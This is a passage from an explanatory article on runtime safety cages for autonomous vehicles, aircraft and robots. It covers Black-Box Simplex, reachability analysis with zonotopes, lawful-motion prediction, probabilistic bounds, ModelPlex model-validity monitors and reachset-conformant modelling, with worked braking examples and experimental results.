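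Blending starts from the new candidate commands and replaces them with stored commands one robot at a time, repeating the safety check after each change. In the worst case, every robot ends up on its stored commands, which are known to be safe together. Blending requires extra safety checks and may be unsuitable for tasks that all the robots must complete together or not at all.

### F-16s guided by neural networks

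The second experiment used a detailed F-16 model with 16 variables per aircraft. The aircraft started around a large circle, flying towards its centre at 807 ft/s (246 m/s), and the primary controller would have flown them all straight across. The backup used neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks compress a huge table designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, so Sheikhi and colleagues had good reason not to trust them with larger groups.

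One experiment compared the networks alone with Black-Box Simplex, which checked for a horizontal separation of 1,500 ft (457 m). The initial stored sequence had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles.

| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

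With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours. The cage let them fly closer to their intended paths, so the smaller separation is an improvement by the standard of transparency. In a seven-aircraft test, where the networks alone allowed a separation of 277 ft, the team reduced the required distance from 1,500 ft to 1,000 and then 500 ft without retraining anything. The cage prevented collisions at every setting.

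In the seven- and fifteen-aircraft cases, the aircraft flew something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. Two faulty controllers can therefore produce a workable manoeuvre if a cage filters their plans. An unprogrammed manoeuvre could also be a drawback with people on board, since Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because its manoeuvre matched their own training.

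The half-foot margin with fifteen aircraft would mean little in real flight, since an F-16 at this speed covers that distance in less than a millisecond. It was enough here because the check simulated a single deterministic future, with no allowance for wind or sensor error. The simulated aircraft also obeyed the same equations as the model in the cage. The tests therefore cannot show how well the method works when its model is inaccurate, though they do show that it can handle bad controllers.

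### Is the check fast enough?

For seven robots, Sheikhi and colleagues also tried checks that allowed for uncertainty by computing all the states the robots could reach. The checks took about 1.5 ms with uncertain sensors and 2 ms with disturbances to the motion, easily fast enough for a command every 300 ms. But the robots' equations were simple and linear, and the team considers this kind of computation currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

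The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. Simulating fifteen aircraft one after another would reduce that to about 3.7 times. The aircraft received a new command every two seconds, which would leave time to simulate only about seven seconds of flight. In the fifteen-aircraft case, they started 56 seconds from the centre of the circle. Checking a one-minute plan in sequence would take about 16 seconds, eight times the interval between commands. Fifteen processors working in parallel could check it in just over a second, not counting the time to run the neural networks. Faster software could also help, since this version ran in Python.

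### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Several newer designs try to make the cage less restrictive. Jäger and colleagues return to verified backups but use several of them for a path-following mobile robot. Their system builds the safe region during operation to suit the current context and can switch safely between backups. It kept the robot safe when the team injected faults and when the primary controller was a neural network trained to imitate another controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the verified and unverified parts cooperate in perception, not only in control. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) also checks safety over a look-ahead horizon during operation, but verifies a learned function meant to show that the system is safe.

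Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, identify a problem with primary controllers that try again after a refusal, as many AI planners do. Suppose a statistical check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands. If all of a planner's proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the cage accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

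where k is the number of attempts. This is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. The planner need not be trying to defeat the cage.

One solution is for the cage to compute a set of acceptable commands before it sees any proposal, and to limit the chance that the set contains even one unsafe command. The primary controller can then make any number of proposals without increasing that chance, and engineers can replace the controller without repeating the safety proof, provided it has no other way to reach the actuators. A deterministic check is also safe against repeated proposals if it uses the machine's true state, because it rejects an unsafe command every time. If it uses an estimate of the state, the remaining risk is that the estimate is wrong.

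A small risk at each check can add up over a long run. Wan and colleagues bound the total risk by adding the risks of all the checks to the risk that the backup's safety proof fails. A cage that checks ten commands a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a risk limit of one in a million per check gives a bound of 3.6% per hour for the checks alone.

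## How does the prediction allow for uncertainty?

The braking simulations so far follow a single future, in which the car brakes at exactly 5 m/s². A real car might brake harder or more gently, so a cage can instead check every future within stated bounds.

Suppose engineers know only that the car can brake at somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s². It is again travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle, and the primary controller requests half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s².

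| Braking | Distance needed if the car accelerates first | Distance needed if it brakes at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s² | 47.0 m | 33.3 m |
| 5 m/s² | 54.4 m | 40.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 65.4 m | 50.0 m |

A cage that assumed 5 m/s² accepted this request. A cage with the wider bounds has to refuse it, because the car might need 65.4 m and has only 60 m. The refusal is safe, since braking at once stops the car within 50 m for every value in the range. If the brakes might take up to 0.3 s to respond, the car could travel another 6 m, which would still leave 4 m of the available 60 m.

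### Reachable sets

The states that the machine could be in at a given time form its reachable set. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard) defines reachability analysis as finding the states a system can reach from all its initial states and for all admissible inputs and parameters. The cage then applies its usual test to every path in the set, which must obey the rules and end in the backup set. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of Black-Box Simplex in which the cage uses ordinary simulation if the motion is deterministic and reachable sets if it is not.

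Many simulations with random braking values would not give the same guarantee, because they might miss a value that causes a collision.

Computers can rarely find the exact reachable set, so engineers compute a larger one that is sure to contain it. If the larger set misses the obstacle, so will the car. The larger set might also touch an obstacle that the car would have missed, so the approximation can cause needless refusals, but it cannot cause collisions as long as the bounds are true.

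### Boxes and zonotopes

The simplest way to describe a reachable set is as a box, with one interval for each variable. After braking at 4 to 6 m/s² for one second, the car from the example is moving at 14 to 16 m/s and has covered 17 to 18 m. This box contains some impossible states, such as a speed of 14 m/s with a distance of 18 m. A car that had slowed to 14 m/s would have covered only 17 m.

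These extra states can multiply when the motion mixes the variables. For example, the position and speed of a load swinging from a crane trace out a circle in suitable units, so a square of possible states rotates as the load swings. After an eighth of a swing, the square has turned by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If the computer draws a new box every eighth of a swing, the box is 16 times its original width after one full swing, although the true range of possible states is the same as at the start. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) notes that splitting the boxes can reduce it, but the computer then has more boxes to process.

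A zonotope avoids the problem because it can turn and lean with the motion. It is a box that a linear map has stretched, rotated or sheared, possibly flattening a box with more dimensions. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) gives the standard definition:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : each α is between −1 and 1 }

Here c is the centre, and each g is a "generator", an arrow that shows how far one source of uncertainty can push the state in either direction. To predict the next moment, the computer applies the equations of motion to the centre and to each arrow, then adds an arrow for any new uncertainty.

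Suppose the sensors measure the braking car's position to within 1 m and its speed to within 0.5 m/s. The car decelerates at 5 m/s², give or take 1 m/s², and this rate stays constant for a second. Each pair of numbers below gives a distance in metres and a speed in m/s.

| | At the start | One second later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | (0, 20) | (17.5, 15) |
| Position error | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
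| Speed error | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Braking error | – | (0.5, 1) |

The speed error now affects the distance too, because a car that was 0.5 m/s faster has gone 0.5 m further. Adding up the arrows gives a distance of 17.5 ± 2 m and a speed of 15 ± 1.5 m/s. A box with the same limits would have 1.7 times the area of the zonotope. For straight-line braking, the extra area doesn't change the worst case, because the car that has gone furthest is also the fastest, and both shapes include it. Zonotopes help more with turning or swinging.

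The list of arrows gets longer with every step that adds uncertainty, which slows the computation. Engineers therefore occasionally replace many small arrows with a few larger ones, although this makes the set slightly bigger.

### Predicting every lawful motion

Other road users are a larger source of uncertainty than the brakes. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) had an automated car check its plans while driving. A plan was safe if the space the car might occupy never overlapped with the space other road users might occupy. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

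The result depends on which motions the prediction allows for other road users. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that if the cage treated every driver in dense traffic as trying to hit the car, it would have to predict a collision every few seconds. One solution is to predict only lawful motions.

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff built a safety layer on this principle and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. A companion paper by Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describes the steps:

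1. The primary planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The cage computes every place that each of them could lawfully occupy at each moment.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which it can guarantee an escape.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all of those places and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing still in a suitable area.
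5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed path up to that point. Otherwise it continues with its last verified plan, including the escape.

The proof uses the same induction as for shielding, starting from a parked car. As in gatekeeper, the car switches to its escape maneuver as late as it safely can, but the cage computes a new maneuver each time instead of using a fixed backup policy. It tries braking first, then a swerve into the next lane if braking is not enough.

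The predicted spaces are smaller if vehicles are assumed to obey traffic law. Take a car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake or accelerate by up to 5 m/s². Three seconds later it could be anywhere along a 42.5 m stretch of road. If it obeys a speed limit of 50 km/h, the stretch shrinks to about 30 m. Other rules remove whole regions. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives the example of a no-passing sign. Its method discards unlawful behaviours, which leaves a smaller region than cutting out only the forbidden part of the road.

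As with RSS, the guarantee is only that the car will not cause a collision. Pek and Althoff's prediction can adjust to an individual road user's misbehaviour, but this does not guarantee that the car can avoid every collision such misbehaviour might cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker, a professor of transport studies, said the 2020 system ensures collision-free travel "in certain specified road and traffic environments".

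### Tests with a BMW

For the 2020 article, the researchers used simulations that closely reflected everyday traffic. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a statement from the Technical University of Munich, Althoff says that the safety layer prevented accidents without any loss of driving performance.

In separate tests reported in the companion paper, Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a real BMW 7 Series, and it stayed safe in all of them. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and steered from side to side, and the cage stopped the car in front of a foam dummy vehicle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The checks in three of these experiments took between 13 and 26 milliseconds. The traffic was simple, though, and some of the hazards were simulated.

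The researchers recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17 km route near Munich, then ran the checks on the recordings to find out how often the cage would intervene in ordinary traffic. On the trip with the most interventions, the cage verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations (98.36%). Pek and Althoff examined the other 101 by hand.

| Reason for the refusal | Number | Justified? |
| --- | --- | --- |
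| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Optimiser failed to find an existing escape | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

Only 0.87% of all checks were unjustified refusals, but that is more than two a minute over a trip of about 23 minutes. Many probably belonged to the same event, as all seven in the last row did. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by about 30%. A driver close behind could have noticed it even if a passenger did not.

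Most of these errors have an obvious remedy. For example, the cage had no right-of-way rules, so it assumed that an oncoming car might turn left across the BMW's path. Adding these rules would shrink the prediction, but safety would then also depend on the other driver giving way.

Later systems combine the same check with other kinds of planner. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every driving behaviour, such as changing lanes, must supply its own fail-safe trajectory along with its plan. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions, and reachable sets restrict the car to the safe ones. The guarantee still covers only behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules.

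### Racing cars with a learned driver

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested a less computationally demanding check on one-tenth-scale racing cars. They used three primary controllers: one that followed a fixed path, one that steered towards the largest gap, and a neural network that steered from camera images.

Twenty times a second, the cage predicted the positions the car could reach over the next second if it held the proposed command. It enclosed them in a chain of boxes and checked whether any box touched a wall, a cone or the predicted position of another car. If so, a slow gap-following controller took over for at least 1.5 s.

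The algorithm always has a result available. It begins with a coarse chain of ten boxes, then repeats the calculation with time steps half as long, which gives tighter boxes. It stops when it estimates that another round would miss the deadline.

The team ran each controller in 12 simulated settings, five times each.

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, no cage | Runs with a collision, with cage |
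| --- | --- | --- |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The cage helped the neural network a lot but made the gap follower worse. The gap follower had ten collisions while using the cage, all at the lowest speed setting. The backup may have been part of the cause, since it drove at no more than 0.3 m/s while the other cars drove at 0.5 m/s.

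The check also lacked the endpoint condition, so it showed that the next second would be safe under the proposed command, but not that the backup could recover afterwards. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture as a whole has no safety proof, because the backup is unverified and the car can enter states from which it cannot avoid a collision. They eliminated the remaining collisions by predicting much further ahead, but the backup then drove far more of the time.

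On the physical car, the check ran on a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots. With a limit of 25 ms, it took about 10 ms on average and missed at most 0.03% of its deadlines. With a limit of 10 ms, it missed up to 1.6%. The narrow track shortened these times somewhat, because the algorithm stopped a calculation whenever it found a possible collision. Still, a small computer can calculate reachable sets quickly enough for a simple four-variable model.

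### Why wide bounds make a vehicle freeze

Each extra source of uncertainty enlarges the reachable set, and a larger set touches more obstacles. With enough uncertainty, every command except stopping fails the check even if the road is clear, so the vehicle is safe but cannot do its job.

Musau and colleagues widened the bounds on the car's acceleration and motor constants and recorded how much of the time the neural network was allowed to drive, first with the car's exact position and then with an estimate from its sensors.

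| Uncertainty in the constants | Network driving, exact position | Network driving, estimated position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 45% | 38% | 1.6% |

Two moderate uncertainties can combine into a very large one. At 45% uncertainty, the predicted area was 16 times as large as with no uncertainty when the exact position was used, and about 240 times as large when the estimated position was used.

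Looking further ahead has a similar effect. A gentle stop is more comfortable than a hard one, but it takes longer, so other road users can travel further before it ends. The table below shows this for a car stopping from 50 km/h. The last column gives the stretch of road that another car might occupy by the end of the stop, if it starts at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² within the speed limit.

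| Braking in the escape | Time to stop | Where the other car might be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m/s² | 1.7 s | 13 m of road |
| 4 m/s² | 3.5 s | 37 m of road |
| 2 m/s² | 6.9 s | 85 m of road |

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) used 4 m/s² for the escape manoeuvre as a compromise. Planning a harder escape lets the car drive more freely but makes the rare intervention more violent. Blocked views make this trade-off worse, because the cage must also allow for road users hidden from the sensors.

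### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

A worst-case check gives unlikely values the same weight as likely ones, while a probabilistic check can accept a command if the chance of harm is small enough.

In the braking example, the requested acceleration is safe as long as the car can brake at 4.43 m/s² or more. Suppose the car's braking follows a bell curve around 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s². The chance that the car brakes too weakly is about 1.2%. A cage with a 2% risk limit would allow the request, but one with a 1% limit would block it, as the worst-case cage does.

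Zheng and colleagues state the general requirement that the system obey the safety rules with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where the engineer chooses ε. Checking this requires accurate probabilities, but the rare conditions that cause accidents have the least data. With a worst-case bound, engineers don't have to estimate how likely each value is, but they still have to justify the bound.

The planner should not ignore something another driver might do just because it is unlikely. The branching plans that Zheng and colleagues describe keep both of the planner's options open, however unlikely the outcome that calls for one of them. If the planner instead committed to one option once the probability of the matching outcome passed, say, 95%, its safety would depend on that probability estimate being reliable.

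The probability that a prediction is right about the whole state can be lower than the probability for each variable. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a state has 13 variables, each with its own 95% interval. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only 51%. To get 95% for the whole state, engineers would have to make each interval about one and a half times as wide, which brings back some of the excess caution.

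### When the cage sees only estimates

Most of the proofs so far assume that the cage knows the machine's current state. A real cage has only sensor readings, so it has to work with a set of states the machine might be in. If engineers can bound the sensor noise, they can compute the set of all states consistent with the readings and the model. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) explains that this set is guaranteed to contain the true state. If engineers know only how likely different errors are, they can compute a set that contains the true state with a stated probability.

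The paper by Wan and colleagues, from September 2026, sets out what a cage can guarantee when the machine's exact state is uncertain. The cage should allow only commands that are safe in every state the machine might be in. Suppose a car brakes at exactly 5 m/s², but its radar can only place the obstacle between 52 and 68 m away. If the car accelerates for half a second and then brakes, it travels 54.4 m before stopping, which is too far if the obstacle is at 52 m. If it holds its speed for half a second and then brakes, it travels 50 m, so the cage can allow this without knowing exactly where the obstacle is. A more precise radar might also let the cage allow the acceleration.

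If the primary controller can try again after a refusal, the risk also depends on how the errors are related. The earlier figure of 40% after ten attempts assumed independent errors. If the same sensor error affects every attempt in the same way, the risk stays at 5%, as for a single attempt. In the worst case, the risks add up to 50% after ten attempts and 100% after twenty.

The remedy was for the cage to fix its list of acceptable commands before receiving any proposal. Wan and colleagues prove that no weaker condition is enough, because the highest chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal, across all possible primary controllers, equals the chance that the list contains an unsafe command. This limit applies even to a controller that has access to the true state and chooses the worst command on the list.

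The guarantee can also cover a whole run, without adding risk at every check. This requires a sequence of sets that, with high probability, contains the true state at all times, and a fixed calculation that turns each set into a list. The total risk is then at most the chance that the true state ever leaves its set plus the chance that the backup's safety proof fails. If each chance is one in 10,000, the total risk is at most two in 10,000, however many commands the controller proposes.

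The sets must remain valid whatever the primary controller does. Error statistics from one controller's test drives may not hold for a new controller that drives faster or takes different routes. Sets based on firm limits for the sensor noise avoid this problem.

Wan and colleagues also prove that no cage can fully overcome poor observations. Imagine a car approaching a parked van that may or may not be hiding a pedestrian. Driving on at full speed is safe only if nobody is there. For any rule the cage might use,

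α + β + δ ≥ 1

- α is the largest chance the engineers allow of listing an unsafe command when there is a pedestrian.
- β is the largest chance they allow of leaving "drive on" off the list when there is not.
- δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

If δ is 0.1 and the engineers allow an α of only 0.01, then β must be at least 0.89. They would have to allow the cage to refuse a harmless command 89% of the time. If the two cases look identical to the sensors, more readings do not help.

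The theorem applies only to commands that are safe in one case and unsafe in the other, so the car does not necessarily have to stop. At 5 m/s, it can brake to a standstill in 2.5 m. If it slows down enough to stop for anyone who steps out, driving on is safe whether or not someone is behind the van, and the cage no longer has to determine which is the case.

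## What happens when the run-time model is wrong?

In the earlier braking example, the car was 49.75 m from an obstacle and moving at 21 m/s when its cage blocked a second burst of acceleration. The cage's model used a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², so the car should have stopped 5.65 m short of the obstacle. If the real brakes provide only 4 m/s², the car needs 55.1 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s.

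The cage followed its rules throughout. The failure began half a second earlier, when the cage accepted the first request because of a planned stop that the real car could not make.

Bounds on the uncertainty help only if the true value lies inside them. The cage that allowed for braking of 4 to 6 m/s² refused the first request, but even that car would crash if its brakes gave only 3 m/s². It would need 66.7 m to stop from 20 m/s and has 60 m. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a safety proof about a model covers the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

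Some cages therefore include a model validity monitor, which checks during operation that the machine still behaves as the model says it can.

### Turning a safety proof into a run-time check

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such a monitor from the safety proof itself. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers write one model of the controller and the physics. In the tank, the controller sets a flow, which is negative when the tank drains, and the water level changes by the flow multiplied by the time.
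2. They use a theorem prover to show that every run of the model is safe. Here the proof needs the controller to choose a flow low enough that the tank cannot overflow before the next check.
3. The prover converts the model into a formula that relates each set of measurements to the one before.
4. During operation, the monitor puts the latest measurements into the formula. If the formula is false, the backup policy takes over and drains the tank.

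For the tank, the formula requires all of the following:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

x′ = x + f t

x ≥ 0, x′ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

- x is the previous water level and x′ is the new one.
- f is the flow that the controller chose, in litres per second.
- t is the time between the two measurements, and ε is the longest time allowed.
- m is the maximum level.

Suppose a tank holds at most 10 litres, contains 9, and is checked every 2 s, so the controller may add at most 0.5 litres per second. If it adds 0.25, the next reading should be 9.5 litres. A reading of 9.7 violates the formula even though the tank has not overflowed, because an extra 0.1 litres per second is coming from a source the model does not include. In practice the formula needs some slack for sensor noise and clock drift, or the backup would take over constantly.

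The proof that this works is another induction. If every pair of successive measurements fits the model, the pairs join into one complete run of the model. The prover has already proved that all such runs are safe, so the machine is safe at the latest measurement.

ModelPlex produces three monitors, which run at different points in the control cycle.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
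| Model monitor | At the start of a cycle | Whether the latest measurements fit the model |
| Controller monitor | Before a command reaches the actuators | Whether the verified controller could have chosen this command |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command reaches the actuators | Whether the machine would stay safe until the next check if the physics deviated by a stated amount |

The controller monitor works much like the switch in a Simplex architecture. The prediction monitor adds a margin for errors in the model's physics. If up to 0.1 litres per second might leak into the 10-litre tank, the controller may add at most 0.4 litres per second instead of 0.5.

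Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank with a maximum level of 1 unit and a check every 2 s. After 4 s the controller commanded too much inflow, and the controller monitor rejected the command. An unmodelled inflow of 0.05 units per second began at 12 s, and the model monitor detected it at 14 s. By then the inflow had added a tenth of the tank's maximum level, but draining the tank still prevented an overflow. The controller monitor could not have detected this inflow, because nothing was wrong with the command.

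This is a single simulation of a very simple machine. The team also generated monitors from existing models of cruise control, speed-limit control, train control and a ground robot. The newer version of their software produced controller monitors with between 12 and 163 arithmetic and logical operators, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a related tool, VeriPhy, which extends the chain of proof from the model to executable code.

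### What a passed check leaves open

A passed model check means that the machine's behaviour was consistent with the model at each sensor reading so far. It does not cover what happened between readings. It also cannot show that the model will be right about the next interval, so ModelPlex needs the prediction monitor and a limit on how far the physics may deviate.

While the braking car accelerates, its measurements contain no information about its brakes, so the model would pass every check by a monitor until the backup policy began. Half a second into the stop, the model predicts a speed of 18.5 m/s and the sensors measure 19 m/s. The monitor can now detect the fault, but the car is 39.75 m from the obstacle and needs 45.1 m to stop.

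Model errors are hard to detect when a safety cage relies on a rarely used manoeuvre. The monitor gets plenty of evidence about ordinary driving but very little about the emergency stop that the safety proof depends on. Gentle braking provides some evidence, but it may not reveal how hard the vehicle can brake.

### Slow drift behind noisy sensors

Sensor noise makes it harder to compare measurements with the model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) describes a monitor that checks whether any true values within the sensor's error of the measurements fit the model, instead of requiring the measurements to match it exactly.

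In one example, an aircraft avoids another that the model assumes is flying at constant speed. The sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 units either way, so two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. Suppose three successive readings are 0.45, 0.57 and 0.69. Neighbouring readings differ by only 0.12, so a monitor that compares each reading with the one before accepts them all.

| Reading | Speeds consistent with this reading | Speeds consistent with all readings so far |
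| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.55 |
| 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.79 | None |

No constant speed fits all three readings, so either the other aircraft must be accelerating or the sensor is less accurate than specified. A monitor can detect this at the third reading by storing only the current lower and upper limits, shown in the last column, instead of every measurement. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the monitor with these rolling limits preserves safety if the sensors stay within their stated error and the controller keeps enough margin for every speed still possible.

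If the sensor fails, the monitor may raise a false alarm or, worse, accept a wrong reading that happens to fit the model. The 2018 proof leaves sensor faults to a separate system that compares several sensors.

### Widening the model to fit recorded behaviour

Before the machine enters service, engineers can look for errors in the model by recording the real machine and widening the model until it covers every recording. A model is "reachset-conformant" if its reachable set at each moment contains everything the real machine could do. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines this in terms of test runs on a physical robot. But engineers have only a limited number of recordings. As *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges, they can check conformance for those recordings but cannot prove it in general.

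Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried the method on a car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight brake applications from 100 km/h, with the brake cold, hot, wet or previously corroded. They first fitted an ordinary model, then added uncertain terms to the pressure response, the friction and the sensor readings. An optimiser then chose ranges for these terms that kept the predictions as narrow as possible while still covering every measurement.

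An ordinary model fitted to six of the runs together had a mean squared error for brake pressure over seven times that of a model fitted to any one of those runs alone. After the widening, one model covered all six runs and the two that the team had held back.

The team then doubled a gain in the pressure controller, as a software update might. The brake pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 s into the run it was partly outside the range the old model predicted. A cage using that model would have mispredicted the brake pressure from the first stop after the update.

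There is a statistical guarantee for unseen runs. On average, the chance that the model covers an entire new run is at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

where p is the number of parameters fitted to the data and n is the number of recorded runs. With six ranges and six runs, this guarantees at most 14%. Guaranteeing 99% with six parameters would take 599 runs. Lützow and colleagues say plainly that eight runs are enough to demonstrate the workflow but not to provide a useful guarantee.

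The new run must also come from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones. All eight recorded runs used the same disc, pads and commanded pressure, so the formula does not cover a gentler stop or worn pads, however many more runs of this kind the team records.

The widened model can also be too weak for some safety rules. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) illustrates this with a pendulum. In a variation on that example, a jolt pushes the pendulum left or right, and in the model it then stays on that side. Suppose the real pendulum is on the left at the first reading and on the right at the second. This recording passes the test because the model allows each position at each reading. The model could therefore be used to prove that the pendulum never changes sides, even though the real one does.

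The simpler test is enough for rules about single moments, such as never touching an obstacle. Rules about the order of events need "trace conformance", which means the model must be able to reproduce each recording from start to finish in a single run.

### Monitoring what the proof assumed

A cage can also monitor individual assumptions directly. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, did this for a simulated delivery robot. They modelled the robot and the obstacles around it as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. A model checker, which searches the model's possible behaviours, confirmed that the robot would always be stationary when an obstacle reached it, assuming that no obstacle moved faster than 0.2 m/s.

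During operation, a monitor compared obstacles' observed speeds with this limit. If it detected an obstacle exceeding the limit within a set distance, the "reaction radius", the robot braked.

The robot still sometimes collided with obstacles that moved too fast, even with a large reaction radius. It also had collisions when the radius was too small, even though the obstacles kept to the assumed speed limit. But a suitable radius reduced collisions, so the monitor extended safe operation somewhat beyond the conditions the team had verified.

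Detecting a false assumption was not always enough, because the robot could already be too close to the obstacle to stop. Suppose the robot covers 1 m while braking for 2 s. An obstacle approaching at the assumed 0.2 m/s covers 0.4 m in that time, so the robot must start braking at least 1.4 m away. If the obstacle is moving at 0.5 m/s, the robot needs 2 m. With a reaction radius of 1.5 m, the monitor detects the false assumption, but the robot still fails to stop in time. The monitor therefore needs a margin based on how badly the assumption might fail, and the proof does not provide that margin.

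There was also a gap between the verified model and the software. The team translated the automata into Python by hand and left out the robot's ability to change lanes. They list verifying the translation as future work.

### Digital twins

A digital twin tracks one particular machine, so it can follow changes that a general model of the same type of machine would miss. But even a good twin will never match the machine exactly. Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues, in *Uncertainty quantification and runtime monitoring using environment-aware digital twins*, list four reasons: the data arrive late and at intervals, the sensors and actuators are noisy, the model is incomplete, and the twin needs time to compute. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and the twin's data are a tenth of a second old, that delay alone puts the twin's estimate 2 m behind the car's true position, unless the twin predicts forward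 to compensate.

The practical problem is deciding how large a mismatch to tolerate. Woodcock and colleagues studied a farm vehicle steered along a straight line at about 1 m/s. They added random noise to its position, heading, steering and speed, and ran 10,000 simulations. For each run, they recorded how far the vehicle strayed beyond a limit 0.1 m from the line, and for how long.

Each simulation contributed only one maximum because violations within a run are not independent. The further the vehicle strays, the harder the controller steers it back, which affects the chance of another violation soon afterwards.

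The proposed monitor makes two comparisons during operation:

- **Noise.** It compares the recent variation in each sensor and actuator signal with the noise in the simulations. If they differ too much, it warns the user that the simulation results no longer apply.
- **Violations.** It compares the size and duration of real violations with the simulated ones. If they do not match, it warns the user that the vehicle is unsafe.

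Checking the noise separately is useful because a vehicle can stay within its limits by luck while its GPS receiver is getting worse. But this approach treats some violations as normal, whereas a cage is supposed to prevent them. If the edge of a ditch is 0.1 m from the line, the vehicle can go over it even when violations are about as frequent as expected. The method is better suited to limits that a vehicle can cross slightly without danger.

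The study used simulated data. Its monitor only raises alerts, so it is not a safety cage. Woodcock and colleagues do list switching to a fail-safe mode as one possible response, along with calling for maintenance or recalibrating the twin. Before letting the twin trigger that switch, engineers would also have to show that the fail-safe mode works when the twin's predictions don't match the vehicle's behavior. Unlike an alert, an automatic switch would give an operator no chance to check the vehicle before the system responds to the mismatch.

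### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A real proof rests on many assumptions, and some of them matter only part of the time. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its proof of safety has six assumptions:

| Assumption | When it matters |
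| --- | --- |
| The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers | Always |
| The vehicle moves as the model predicts | Always |
| Errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline are bounded | Always |
| Errors in the distance to an obstacle are bounded | When the vehicle detects an obstacle |
| The detector reports no obstacles that are not there | When the vehicle detects an obstacle |
| The detector misses no obstacles | When the vehicle detects none |

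The paper's formula appears to swap the last two conditions. It requires no missed obstacles when the vehicle has detected an obstacle, and no false detections when it has not. The explanation next to the formula matches the logic in the table.

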